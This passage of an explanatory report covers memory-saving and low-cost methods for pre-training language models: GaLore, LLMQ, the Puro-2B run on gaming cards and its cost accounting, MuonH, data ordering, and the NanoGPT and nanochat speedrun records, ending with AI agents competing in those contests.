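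2. At each update, it calculates a smaller gradient, R = PᵀG.
3. The optimizer keeps its running averages for R only and calculates a small update from them.
4. Multiplying that update by P restores it to full size, and the software adds it to the weights.

If P holds 1,024 directions, the two running averages shrink from 33.6 million numbers to 8.4 million. P adds 4.2 million, so the saving is 62.5 per cent. The software has to choose new directions regularly, because otherwise the weights could only move along the same 1,024. Changing directions also distinguishes GaLore from the adapters used for fine-tuning on phones, which leave the original weights frozen.

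Zhao and colleagues combined this with 8-bit running averages, updated each layer as soon as its gradient was ready, and then immediately discarded the gradient. Training a 7-billion-parameter model then needed 22 GB of memory, which would fit on a 24 GB gaming card if it processed no more than about 500 tokens at a time. In a speed test with a smaller model, the method was 17 per cent slower than AdamW with 8-bit averages.

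The GaLore paper became known for showing that a gaming card could pre-train a 7-billion-parameter model, but all its experiments ran on data-centre GPUs. That model's run used 64 A100s and covered 19.7 billion tokens, fewer than three per parameter. GaLore ended with a perplexity of 14.65, against 14.61 for the 8-bit optimizer. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

A longer test supports the accuracy result. In *GaLore 2*, Su, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens with 256 H100s. GaLore was slightly behind the 8-bit optimizer for the first 150 billion tokens, then moved ahead, and the two finished level. The original method for choosing directions took up to 20 minutes each time. Repeating it about 950 times, as a run of this length requires, could add 13 days. Su and colleagues used an approximate method that was 15 times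 as fast and no less accurate.

Saving more memory does reduce accuracy. *Q-GaLore* (2024) reports storing the weights in 8 bits as well, which cut the memory needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model to about 15 GB, so it fit on a 16 GB RTX 4060 Ti. After 5.2 billion tokens, the model's perplexity was 18.83, compared with 17.94 for GaLore with 16-bit weights. Its loss was about 1.7 per cent higher, similar to the gap NVIDIA found with 4-bit training.

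The method in *Omni-Masked Gradient Descent* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) saves memory by updating only part of the model at a time. A mask freezes most of the layers, which then need no gradients or running averages. After a while, the software freezes a different set. An earlier method, LISA, chose the active layers at random, so some could go much longer than others without an update. The new method works through all the layers before repeating any, and enlarges each layer's gradients to make up for the time it spends frozen.

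The paper compares the memory needed to pre-train a 7-billion-parameter model, with everything in 16 bits and two of the 32 middle layers active at a time:

| Method | Weights | Gradients | Optimizer | Activations and other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 12.55 GB | 12.55 GB | 25.10 GB | 14.66 GB | 64.86 GB |
| GaLore | 12.55 GB | 12.55 GB | 1.73 GB | 4.40 GB | 31.23 GB |
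| Masked layers | 12.55 GB | 1.24 GB | 2.48 GB | 3.29 GB | 19.56 GB |

The masked version would fit on a 24 GB card, although it was measured on a larger workstation card. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GaLore, because the version of GaLore tested keeps all the gradients until the end of the backward pass. Zhao and colleagues reduced memory use to 22 GB by discarding the gradients layer by layer.

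LISA uses the same amount of memory as the new method, so any advantage must come from better learning. Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of updates needed to bring the gradient below a small value ε grows no faster than 1/ε³, compared with a guarantee of 1/ε⁴ for similar methods. Halving ε therefore multiplies the upper bound on updates by 8 instead of 16.

The experiments give less reason to expect the new method to produce good large language models. An image classifier trained from scratch on ImageNet reached 65.3 per cent accuracy with the method, 64.1 with random masks and 69.1 with ordinary training. The only language model that Yang and colleagues pre-trained to test quality had 124 million parameters. It learned faster with the new method than with LISA, but this doesn't show how a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the method would compare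 with one trained in the ordinary way.

### LLMQ: 7 billion parameters on a 16 GB card

Schultheis and Alistarh (2025), in *LLMQ*, took a different approach. They kept AdamW and ordinary full gradients, and wrote a new training program for gaming cards that combines FP8 arithmetic, recomputation and offloading. Their smallest card was a 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti. At first it could train a model with 0.5 billion parameters but not one with 1.5 billion. They made room in stages:

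1. The card recomputes whole layers during the backward pass.
2. The running averages and master weights take 16 bits each instead of 32. Stochastic rounding keeps small changes to the averages from disappearing.
3. The averages and master weights move to main memory, which makes room for a 3-billion-parameter model.
4. The card calculates its output in chunks. The model's scores for every possible next token had become one of the largest items in memory. Together with a similar change to attention, this let the card process 24 passages at once instead of 10.
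5. With more passages to process, the card spends longer on each layer, which leaves time to move the gradients and remaining weights as well. It then holds only two layers at once, one in use and one in transit.

The last step makes a 7-billion-parameter model fit in the graphics card's memory. Schultheis and Alistarh estimate that training it also needs 54 GB of main memory, about the limit for a high-end gaming PC.

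The table gives the speeds measured with FP8 and the training times calculated from them, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio is a common rule of thumb for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute.

| Parameters | One RTX 5060 Ti (16 GB) | One RTX 4090 (24 GB) | Four RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 16,500 tokens/s, 7 days | 47,000 tokens/s, 2.5 days | 181,000 tokens/s, 15 hours |
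| 1.5 billion | 5,700 tokens/s, 61 days | 20,000 tokens/s, 17 days | 71,000 tokens/s, 5 days |
| 3 billion | 3,100 tokens/s, 224 days | 10,600 tokens/s, 66 days | 38,000 tokens/s, 18 days |
| 7 billion | 1,400 tokens/s, 3.2 years | 4,300 tokens/s, 1 year | 16,500 tokens/s, 98 days |
| 14 billion | – | 2,000 tokens/s, 4.4 years | 7,800 tokens/s, 1.1 years |
| 32 billion | – | – | 3,400 tokens/s, 6 years |

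For the 7-billion-parameter model on the smallest card, the calculation is:

(20 × 7 × 10^9 tokens) ÷ 1,400 tokens per second = 10^8 seconds ≈ 3.2 years

Doubling a model's size roughly quadruples training time, because it doubles both the number of tokens and the arithmetic for each one. Developers of small models tend to train for much longer than this rule suggests. A single RTX 4090 would need 36 years to train a 7-billion-parameter model at Puro-2B's ratio of about 700 tokens per parameter.

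Training takes this long even though the software uses much of the cards' capacity. In the conference version of the paper, Schultheis and Alistarh (2026) put utilisation at around 50 per cent, and some single-card results are higher. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 70 per cent on the RTX 5060 Ti and 61 per cent on the RTX 4090. The four-card run with 32 billion parameters reached 51 per cent. Better software could at most double these speeds on the same cards with the same number formats.

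Four cards trained the 7-billion-parameter model 3.8 times as fast as one, even though gaming cards can't normally exchange data directly. LLMQ sends the data through main memory using the cards' built-in copying hardware, which works while the rest of the chip calculates. On a 14-billion-parameter model, this method processed 7,800 tokens a second, compared with 4,300 using NVIDIA's standard communication software.

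### Time against money

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) examined what university researchers could afford to train. Of the 50 researchers it surveyed, 85 per cent had no budget for renting cloud computers, and most could use one to eight GPUs for a few days at a time.

Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that a $130,000 machine with four H100s could train Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, in 8 days, and that a $4,000 machine with two RTX 3090s would take 108 days. The difference in cost per run is smaller. If each machine is used constantly for five years, a run's share of the purchase price is about $600 on the H100s and $240 on the RTX 3090s, before electricity.

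A shortage of memory can also make training slower. One RTX 3090 would need 370 days to train Pythia-1B, more than three times as long as two cards would, probably because two cards can divide the training data in memory and process more text at once. On machines with several GPUs, the best combination of memory-saving methods cut training time by up to 71 per cent, but a typical combination made training slower.

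Khandelwal and colleagues found no way to train the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on a single RTX 3090. LLMQ has since run a model of that size on a card with less memory, so the main obstacle at 7 billion parameters is now computation rather than memory. Training such a model on 140 billion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10^21 FLOP on any hardware, and recomputing every layer raises this to about 7.8 × 10^21. Masking can reduce the computation, since a frozen layer skips up to a third of its arithmetic, but in the ImageNet test the masked model was less accurate after the same number of passes through the data.

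These speed tests also don't measure how good the finished models would be, which only a completed training run can establish. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps on random data and extrapolated to a full run. Schultheis and Alistarh did pre-train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens, and in a shorter comparison its loss with FP8 stayed close to the loss with 16-bit arithmetic. At 7 and 14 billion parameters they only fine-tuned existing models, and at 32 billion they measured only speed. They also warn that 8-bit training sometimes works in short runs and fails in longer ones.

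## Complete training runs on consumer graphics cards

A finished run shows whether training stays stable throughout, and it produces a model that outsiders can test. Most finished runs on gaming cards have used a single card to train a model of a few hundred million parameters at most. Puro-2B is much larger and was trained on up to 96 cards.

### Runs on one card

In *Cramming*, Geiping and Goldstein (2022) tested how good a language model they could train on one GPU in one day. They chose the same type of model as BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words and is better suited to classifying text than to writing it. Their rules banned the use of existing models at any stage, including to filter the training text. The smallest card they used was an RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card from 2018. At peak speed, it can perform about 5 × 10^18 FLOP in a day. The original BERT run had 136 times as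 much compute by the same measure.

Shrinking the model to fit the compute budget didn't help. Smaller models processed more text in a day but learned less from each token, so nearly every design reached about the same loss. The changes that helped made each update faster while keeping the number of parameters almost constant. The finished models often came close to BERT on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and sometimes beat it.

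Hobbyists have since trained models that write text. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28*, Thomas (2025) describes training a 163-million-parameter model on an RTX 3090. He was encouraged by nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's training program, which had produced a model more than three times as large in about four hours. Karpathy used eight GPUs, each with over three times the memory of Thomas's card.

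Lyra-326M, from December 2026, was trained on 6.4 billion tokens, about 20 per parameter, using only an RTX 3060 Ti with 8 GB of memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model takes up 5.2 GB during training, so it fits on the card without offloading. By the compute rule, this run took about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, and Puro-2B took roughly 1,300 times as much.

### Puro-2B's two phases

Luo and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing released Puro-2B in August 2026. They used the layer design of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B but started training from random weights. The table gives the main figures for the run.

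| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 cards | 24 | 96 |
| Tokens | 439 billion | 960 billion |
| Time | 10.4 days | 7.2 days |
| Cost by the team's accounting | $1,840 | $5,050 |
| English text | 73% | 59% |
| Mathematics | 7% | 18% |
| Code | 8% | 12% |

Most of the remaining text was Chinese. An investment firm, Yanfu Investments, helped to provide the extra cards for the second phase.

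The team chose its training text by training a 0.6-billion-parameter model on samples from many public datasets and comparing the results on 15 tests. Quality varied a lot within a single dataset. The highest-scoring part of one web collection ranked third among 39 samples, while a sample from a quarter of the way down the same collection's score ranking came eleventh. The team kept only about the top 5 per cent of that collection for the second phase.

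Each server held eight cards, and the servers were connected by a 400-gigabit network, thousands of times as fast as a home connection's upload speed. Because the training state would fill a card's 32 GB, Luo and colleagues split each copy of the model across two cards in the first phase and four in the second. Cards sharing a copy passed activations to each other, and the separate copies combined their gradients at every update. Each update covered 6.3 million tokens, so the run needed only about 222,000 updates.

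Modified driver software also helped, more than doubling the speed at which 24 cards combined data, from 8.9 to 19.9 GB/s. The same recipe works with standard drivers, but more slowly.

Utilisation was about 73 per cent in the first phase, measured against a peak that allows for the mix of 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. It fell to about 59 per cent in the second because the larger group of cards spent more time exchanging gradients. Four times as many cards therefore worked only 3.2 times as fast. 24 cards running at the first phase's speed could have finished the whole run in about 33 days instead of 18, for about $1,000 less.

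Puro-2B was trained in FP8 throughout, with no 16-bit warm-up. Short tests could not show whether 8-bit training on gaming cards would work over a long run, but Puro-2B shows that it can, at least for a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

### The MuonH optimizer

Muon evens out the strength of an update's different directions. MuonH also controls the overall size of each weight matrix, measured by its norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If R is the norm of a matrix W at the start of training, u is Muon's proposed update and η is the learning rate, MuonH works as follows:

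1. It divides u by its own norm, which leaves only the direction.
2. It moves the weights a distance of ηR: W ← W − ηR × u/‖u‖.
3. It rescales W so that its norm is R again.

For example, a matrix with two entries, (3, 4), has a norm of 5. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the update points along the first entry, the weights move by 0.5 to (2.5, 4). Rescaling them back to a norm of 5 gives about (2.65, 4.24).

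The method relies on the normalisation layers in current language models, which cancel most of the effect of a matrix's overall size. Doubling every entry hardly changes the output, so what matters is the size of an update relative to the size of the matrix. This ratio is the effective learning rate:

effective learning rate = η × ‖u‖ ÷ ‖W‖

MuonH always keeps the ratio equal to η, whereas with ordinary Muon it drifts as the weights grow or shrink, whatever schedule the developer has set for η. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, which introduced the method under the name Hyperball, also reports that good learning rates carry over better to wider and deeper models. A small team can therefore look for settings on a small model and reuse them on a larger one.

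Luo and colleagues tested where the benefit comes from by training a 170-million-parameter model in three ways. MuonH finished with a loss of 3.029 and ordinary Muon with 3.073. In the third run, they used ordinary Muon but adjusted η at every step to match MuonH's effective learning rate, and the loss was 3.030. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the schedule rather than from fixing the norm. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) supports this explanation by showing that changing Muon's learning-rate schedule is enough to reproduce the behaviour of a Hyperball optimizer.

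The team measured the saving by training models of five sizes, from 0.17 to 1.7 billion parameters, with each optimizer. MuonH needed about 16 per cent less compute than Muon to reach the same performance, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.19. The true gain could be smaller, because the team searched for Muon's best settings only at the two smallest sizes and extrapolated them to the other three. The tests also used 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 700 in the final run.

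MuonH may not have been the best choice for such large batches either. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026), it beat ShampooH, another optimizer with the same fixed-norm rule, at the smallest batch size, 128,000 tokens. ShampooH did better at the three larger sizes, up to 2 million tokens, although the difference at 512,000 was tiny. Puro-2B's batches were three times as large as the largest tested there.

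### Data order and checkpoint averaging

In the second phase, Luo and colleagues also controlled the order of the text. Many public datasets include a quality score for each document, but the scores from different datasets are not comparable. The team therefore sorted each dataset separately, from worst to best, and cut it into 376 slices. They trained the model on the first slice of every dataset, then the second, and so on, so the quality of the text rose steadily while the mix of subjects stayed about the same.

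This order conflicts with the usual learning-rate schedule, which makes updates smaller towards the end, so the best text arrives when it can change the weights least. To get round this, the team stopped lowering the learning rate for the last 29 billion tokens and averaged the weights of six copies of the model saved late in training. Averaging smooths out the fluctuations that larger updates cause. The change to the schedule was modest, because by then the learning rate had fallen to about 4 per cent of its value at the start of the phase.

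| Second-phase recipe | Average score on 15 tests |
|---|---|
| Random order, falling learning rate | 56.0 |
| Sorted order, falling learning rate | 57.2 |
| Sorted order, constant rate at the end, no averaging | 57.1 |
| Sorted order, constant rate at the end, six copies averaged | 57.8 |

The evidence is better for sorting than for the constant rate and averaging. When the team began the constant rate 3,000 updates earlier, the averaged model scored 56.8, lower than with sorting alone. The team then chose the best version as its final model using the same 15 tests it reports, so part of that model's lead may be luck.

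The team did not check all the training text for test questions, so some of the benefit of sorting may come from the model having seen them. To see whether the advantage would last, they fine-tuned the random-order model and the final model on the same examples. In two experiments on school mathematics, the final model stayed ahead by 1.8 and 2.0 points. In a third, with more varied examples, it led by 1.2 points across the 15 tests. The advantage is therefore more than a brief effect of seeing good text last, although fine-tuning would not necessarily erase memorised answers.

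### Why the gains do not multiply

Luo and colleagues measured the benefit of each part of the recipe separately:

| Change | Compared with | Gain | Effect on training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | rented H200 | 2.7× peak arithmetic per dollar | none |
| FP8 | 16-bit arithmetic | 1.34× speed at equal quality | about 2% more |
| MuonH | Muon | 1.19× less compute | about 16% less |
| Sorted text | random order | 1.65× lower cost | less |
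| Full second-phase recipe, including sorting | random order | 2.40× lower cost | less |

Multiplying the four main gains gives an estimated tenfold reduction in training cost compared with an ordinary recipe. Nobody has tested this estimate by training a model without any of the four, and each gain was measured against a different baseline. The FP8 and MuonH figures come from short training runs on small models, while the second-phase figure comes from the full-size model.

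The 2.40 also depends on a long extrapolation. The team trained five random-order versions of the model, with second phases of between 60 and 960 billion tokens, and fitted this curve:

score = a + b × log₂(total cost − cost of phase 1)

On the fitted curve, each doubling of spending on the second phase adds about one point to the average score. A random-order model would cost about $16,550 to reach 57.8, or 2.40 times the actual cost of $6,891. It would need more than 3 trillion training tokens, while the longest random-order run covered 1.4 trillion.

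Small differences in score therefore correspond to large differences in cost. If the final model had scored half a point lower, the gain would be about 1.8 instead of 2.40. The last doubling that the team tested added less than half a point. The team acknowledges in the model card, thu-pacman's *Puro 2B Base*, that the curve is based on five single runs and has no uncertainty interval.

### What the $6,891 pays for

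The headline cost covers 22,514 hours of graphics card time for the final run, but not data preparation, trial and failed runs, evaluation, storage, networking or the researchers' labour. Luo and colleagues state these exclusions and present the figure as the cost of repeating the run, not of developing the model.

Some of the missing computation can be estimated from the paper. The 39 dataset tests used about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, and the small models for the FP8 and MuonH comparisons used about 1.6 × 10^21, which together equal a sixth of the final run. The five random-order versions were more expensive, since their second phases covered 1.86 trillion tokens in total, which would cost about $9,800 at the team's own rate. Someone repeating the recipe can skip these experiments, but a team developing a new recipe would need to run its own.

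The price of the cards also favours Puro-2B, because $0.31 an hour is the team's own cost over five years of constant use. The estimates for rival models use market rents, which also have to cover the owner's profit and idle time. By the team's figures, an eight-card server costs $1,763 a month, or about $106,000 over five years, so the 12 servers in the second phase would cost nearly $1.3 million over that period. A laboratory that kept them busy only half the time would pay almost twice as much per useful hour. However, some private providers confirmed that they charge rates similar to the team's.

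The run would still be affordable at market rent, costing about $19,000 on H200s if they achieved the same utilisation. On a single RTX 5090, it would take about 2.6 years, even with a memory-saving method to make the model fit.

Runs on rented data-centre cards can be just as cheap. The small model little-lm cost $998 to train this way. *Speedrunning GPT3* describes CloverLM, a 4-billion-parameter model trained in 4-bit arithmetic for about 1,600 hours on NVIDIA's B300 data-centre GPUs. The main run cost an estimated $5,600 at the cheapest rental rates and $10,000 at ordinary ones. A team can therefore train a small model for less than $10,000 on gaming cards, or for a similar amount on rented data-centre cards.

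### Training compute compared with other small models

Luo and colleagues tested Puro-2B and competing models with the same software and estimated what each would cost to train. The table also lists training compute, calculated from their GPU-time estimates or from parameter and token counts.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Estimated cost | Average score on 15 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B, shorter random-order run | 1.1 × 10^22 | $4,400 | 55.5 |
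| YuLan-Mini-2.4B | 1.6 × 10^22 | $48,000 | 58.8 |
| Puro-2B | 1.7 × 10^22 | $6,900 | 57.8 |
| Falcon-H1-Deep-1.5B | 2.8 × 10^22 | $36,000 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 6.5 × 10^22 | $84,000 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.7 × 10^23 | $217,000 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.7 × 10^23 | $479,000 | 65.3 |

The estimates for Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B correspond to about 7 trillion and 18 trillion training tokens, respectively. The 18 trillion figure is for the whole Qwen2.5 family, so it may not be exact for this model, and the same is true of the figure for Falcon-H1-Deep. The cost estimates for most competing models assume 70 per cent utilisation on H100s, which is optimistic, so the actual costs were probably higher.

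Puro-2B beat Qwen2-1.5B with about a quarter of the training compute and a twelfth of the estimated cost. It came within three points of Qwen2.5-1.5B on average, with about a tenth of the compute. It trailed that model by an average of 4.0 points on the four mathematics and programming tests and 2.5 points on the eleven reasoning and knowledge tests.

The paper's title claims a model as good as Qwen2-1.5B for less than $5,090, a price that plays on the name of the card. The shorter run, which cost about $4,400, supports this claim only narrowly. It scored 0.4 points higher than Qwen2-1.5B overall, but lower in mathematics and programming. That lead is close to a tie, because changing only the last few per cent of training moved Puro-2B's score by more than a point.

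YuLan-Mini's developers trained it on 48 data-centre GPUs and published the recipe in 2025. It scored one point higher than Puro-2B with slightly less training compute, but cost an estimated seven times as much. Falcon-H1-Deep scored nearly six points higher than Puro-2B with about 1.7 times the compute. Puro-2B's main advance over these models is therefore its lower cost. The saving comes from cheaper cards and faster arithmetic, so a compute threshold would not reflect it.

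### The compute behind synthetic text

The FLOP count for Puro-2B also omits the compute that larger models used to generate some of its training data. Two of the model's data sources, both from NVIDIA, consist of text or code written by AI models. Luo and colleagues used 137 billion tokens from one and 43 billion from the other, together about 13 per cent of the training text. Other datasets in the mixture may also contain AI-written material.

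At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, writing 180 billion tokens takes this much computation for every 10 billion active parameters in the writing model:

2 × (10 × 10^9) × (180 × 10^9) = 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP

This is about a fifth of the training compute for Puro-2B. If the writing model had 50 billion active parameters, generating the text would have taken slightly more compute than training Puro-2B. The estimate leaves out the prompts the model had to read, any text NVIDIA discarded, and the much larger amount of compute used to train the writing model.

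NVIDIA's work in generating the text can be left out of an estimate of what a small team can now afford, because NVIDIA has already done it and allows others to train on the text at almost no cost. But the work should be counted when estimating how much compute a model of this quality requires, because part of the learning took place in a larger model and was passed to the smaller one through the text.

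Geiping and Goldstein avoided this problem by excluding existing models from their pipeline. They argued that imitating a large model, or using one to filter data, tests how well knowledge can be compressed and transferred. Puro-2B started from random weights, but its training data includes other models' work, so its results are weaker evidence than those of *Cramming* for what a gaming card can achieve without help from existing models.

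### How far these models are from the frontier

Puro-2B is strong evidence that a small laboratory with a few dozen gaming cards can pre-train a useful 2-billion-parameter model. Luo and colleagues published the weights, code and data recipe, so others can check the scores and repeat the run. The model is limited. It answered 25.8 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter experimental models scored about 62.6 per cent on the same test. Puro-2B solved 31 per cent of the short programming problems in HumanEval and 30 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems. It can process only 4,096 tokens at once, and it needs further training before it can work as an assistant.

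CloverLM's developers aimed for the quality of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, and report reaching the level of OPT-175B, a similar model, on multiple-choice tests. A training run costing less than $10,000 can therefore match a leading model from about six years ago on these tests, though they cover only part of what such a model can do.

Larger models would strain both the speed and the memory of this hardware. DeepSeek-V3, which is two years old, took about 200 times as much training compute as Puro-2B. At the speed of the second phase, the 96 cards would need nearly six years to do that much arithmetic. At 16 bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's training state would take up 10.7 terabytes, while the cards have about 3 terabytes of memory between them.

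## Public contests: training the same small model faster

Puro-2B was cheap to train mainly because its developers used gaming cards and 8-bit arithmetic. Public contests give better evidence about algorithms. When every contestant must reach the same result on the same machine, nobody can win by finding cheaper chips. A faster time has to come from doing less arithmetic or using the hardware more efficiently.

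The best-known contest is the NanoGPT speedrun, which the researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024. Contestants train a small language model on eight H100s until its loss on a sample of web text falls to 3.28. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27. The target comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, whose program llm.c reached it in 45 minutes. Karpathy was reproducing the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. That version has 124 million parameters, about a sixteenth as many as Puro-2B.

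BlinkDL reports in *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV* that Karpathy's program takes 90 minutes on eight A100s and 45 minutes on eight H100s. If contestants could choose their chips, switching from A100s to the newer H100s would count as a twofold improvement.

The rules in Jordan's *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024) also fix the stream of training tokens, but contestants may change the model, the optimizer and the batch size. Because the loss varies from run to run, contestants must submit enough runs to show, at the 1 per cent significance level, that the average loss meets the target. The recorded time excludes compiling the software, which took about five minutes in early 2025.

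### From 45 minutes to under 7 seconds

| Date | Record | Speed-up since the start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | – |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes | 15× |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19× |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 31× |
| June 2026 | about 77 seconds | 35× |
| October 2026, previous record | 39.9 seconds | 68× |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 403× |

The record stayed near three minutes until July 2025 and then began to fall again, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025). Most records since January 2025 have cut the time by less than 3 per cent.

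The latest record, described in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026), takes a very different approach by giving the model a lookup table. The table lists the tokens that most often follow each n-gram, a sequence of n tokens. After "once upon a", for example, it would list "time". The model receives these tokens as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The server's main processors, which earlier entries had left mostly idle, build the table from 37 billion tokens of text, nearly four times as many as Karpathy's original run used for training.

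The hints help most with rare passages that a small model would not normally remember. On extracts from *Moby-Dick* and other texts that appear only one to five times in the 37 billion tokens, a model typically gave the correct token a probability of 1 to 3 per cent without hints and 83 to 97 per cent with them. However, most of the overall gain came from ordinary phrases.

This record only loosely counts as training the same model faster, because much of the knowledge is in the table instead of the weights, and the model needs the table whenever it runs. Building the table is mostly counting, so a FLOP total would also leave out most of that work. The 35-fold gain up to June 2026 is a better guide to progress in training itself.

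### Less arithmetic or faster chips

Many records combine several changes, but some isolate one kind of saving:

| Change | Time before | Time after | Main saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon optimizer | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | fewer FLOP |
| Newer version of PyTorch | 13.1 min | 12.0 min | better chip use |
| 16-bit activations | 8.2 min | 7.8 min | better chip use |
| Removing part of the first layer | 163.9 s | 163.0 s | fewer FLOP |
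| Lookup table for pairs of tokens | 104.9 s | 99.3 s | fewer FLOP |
| Faster code for one step of each layer | 75.96 s | 75.36 s | better chip use |
| N-gram hints | 39.9 s | 6.7 s | fewer FLOP |

Muon saves FLOP by reaching the target with fewer tokens. A lookup table saves FLOP because the network fetches stored results instead of doing some calculations.

Over the whole contest, reducing the FLOP per run shortened training far more than using the chips more efficiently did. By January 2025, training time had fallen 15-fold and the number of training tokens had fallen 14-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. By the compute rule, the drop in tokens cut a run from about 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP to 5.4 × 10^17.

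In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) used AI models to estimate the FLOP for each record up to early 2026. Better chip use made training only about 1.1 times as fast, partly because llm.c already used the chips efficiently. FLOP savings accounted for nearly all the rest of the speedup. The estimate is rough. The PyTorch upgrade and 16-bit activations alone made training about 1.15 times as fast, so either other changes made chip use less efficient or the FLOP estimates are slightly off.

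Unlike most of Puro-2B's savings, these gains would therefore count towards a compute threshold. But they come from very small runs. Even Karpathy's 45-minute run used less than a millionth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The contest also makes recent progress look faster than it was, because early contestants were largely catching up with published research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the 77 records set by 36 contributors up to March 2026. Of the 31-fold speed-up, ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas contributed a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest contributed a factor of 1.6. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records introduced something new. The early catching up is one reason to be careful when comparing the contest with experiments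 that test methods one at a time.

### Matching GPT-2 for less than $100

Karpathy runs a related contest with nanochat, the training program that encouraged Thomas to train a model on a gaming card. The goal is to match the CORE score of the largest GPT-2, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. CORE is an average of 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Contestants can change the training text as well as the algorithms.

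Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's comparison of nanochat with the original GPT-2. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 for 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices, for about $43,000. In January 2026, nanochat beat GPT-2's score after 3.04 hours of training on eight H100s, for about $73, which is roughly 600 times cheaper. The nanochat run used 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP, according to its log.

Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) lists three more records set by early March. FP8 arithmetic reduced the time to 2.91 hours, and larger batches reduced it to 2.76. Switching to NVIDIA's ClimbMix dataset gave the largest reduction, to 2.02 hours. The dataset may account for slightly less than the full reduction, because the previous model had overshot the target by more. Later in March the record fell to 1.65 hours, or about $40 at the same rental price.

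A single RTX 5090, a gaming card, could perform the 4.33 × 10^19 training operations in about five days at half its peak 16-bit speed. The resulting model would be weak by current standards, and Karpathy compares talking to it with talking to a kindergartener.

### Dividing up the 600-fold fall

The cost formula from the first section divides the fall into three parts. The table combines the logged nanochat run with chip speeds, rental prices and estimates of GPT-2's training from Gundlach and Karpathy.

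| | OpenAI, 2019 | nanochat, January 2026 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 9 × 10^20 FLOP | 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP | 21× |
| Utilisation | about 11% | 50% | 4.5× |
| Peak arithmetic per dollar | 1.9 × 10^17 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP | 6.3× |
| Cost | $43,000 | $73 | 590× |

Cheaper hardware therefore explains a factor of about 6, better use of the chips 4 or 5, and better algorithms and data about 20.

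GPT-2's training compute is the least certain figure, because OpenAI did not report how many passes it made over the training text. The table uses Karpathy's estimate of 100 billion tokens, or about ten passes. Gundlach also discusses an estimate of 20 passes, which would make the saving in FLOP about 44-fold and the improvement in utilisation only about twofold, with no change to the hardware factor.

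Gundlach made a similar calculation for the period up to 2024, when Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 for $672. Gundlach attributes a factor of 10 to hardware, 3 to fewer FLOP and about 2.25 to everything else, mainly better utilisation. The hardware factor is probably too high, because it is based on NVIDIA's advertised speed for the H100, which is double the chip's speed in ordinary training. Correcting this reduces the hardware factor to about 5.5 and raises the remainder to about 4. Most of the improvement in utilisation since 2019 therefore came before the speedrun began, which fits the small gain Gundlach found within the contest.

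The threefold saving in FLOP by 2024 came from data. Karpathy's model matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, after training on fewer than 30 billion tokens of educational web text. Better text explains only part of this saving, since OpenAI had trained on the same text many times. Gundlach argues that OpenAI could have saved much of the compute by using more text of the same quality and training on it once.

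That leaves roughly a sevenfold saving between 2024 and January 2026. Algorithms probably account for most of it, since Karpathy notes that many of nanochat's latest improvements came from the speedrun. The split is approximate because the 2024 comparison used HellaSwag and the 2026 one used CORE.

Other estimates differ widely. METR cites Parker Whitfill's estimate of a 707-fold speed-up on fixed hardware since 2019. The comparable figure in the table, compute multiplied by utilisation, is about 94. Whitfill's estimate relies on the speedrun, where gains may be larger because the model is the smallest GPT-2. Gundlach estimates that better data and better use of it gave about a tenfold saving for the smallest GPT-2, compared with three- to fourfold for the largest.

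### AI agents as contestants

AI agents, which are language models that write code and run experiments with little human help, now compete in these contests too. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) gave agents the code for one human speedrun record and asked them to reproduce the next. Across 19 such tasks, even the best agents recovered less than half of the human speed-up.

By March 2026, four official records credited an agent alongside a human. METR judged the ideas fairly shallow, although one agent found that the compiled code was ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR does not conclude that agents have worse ideas than people, because four records are too few and recent human records were similar. It is also unclear how much the humans directed the agents, how many attempts failed, or whether the agents had seen the ideas in their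 training data.

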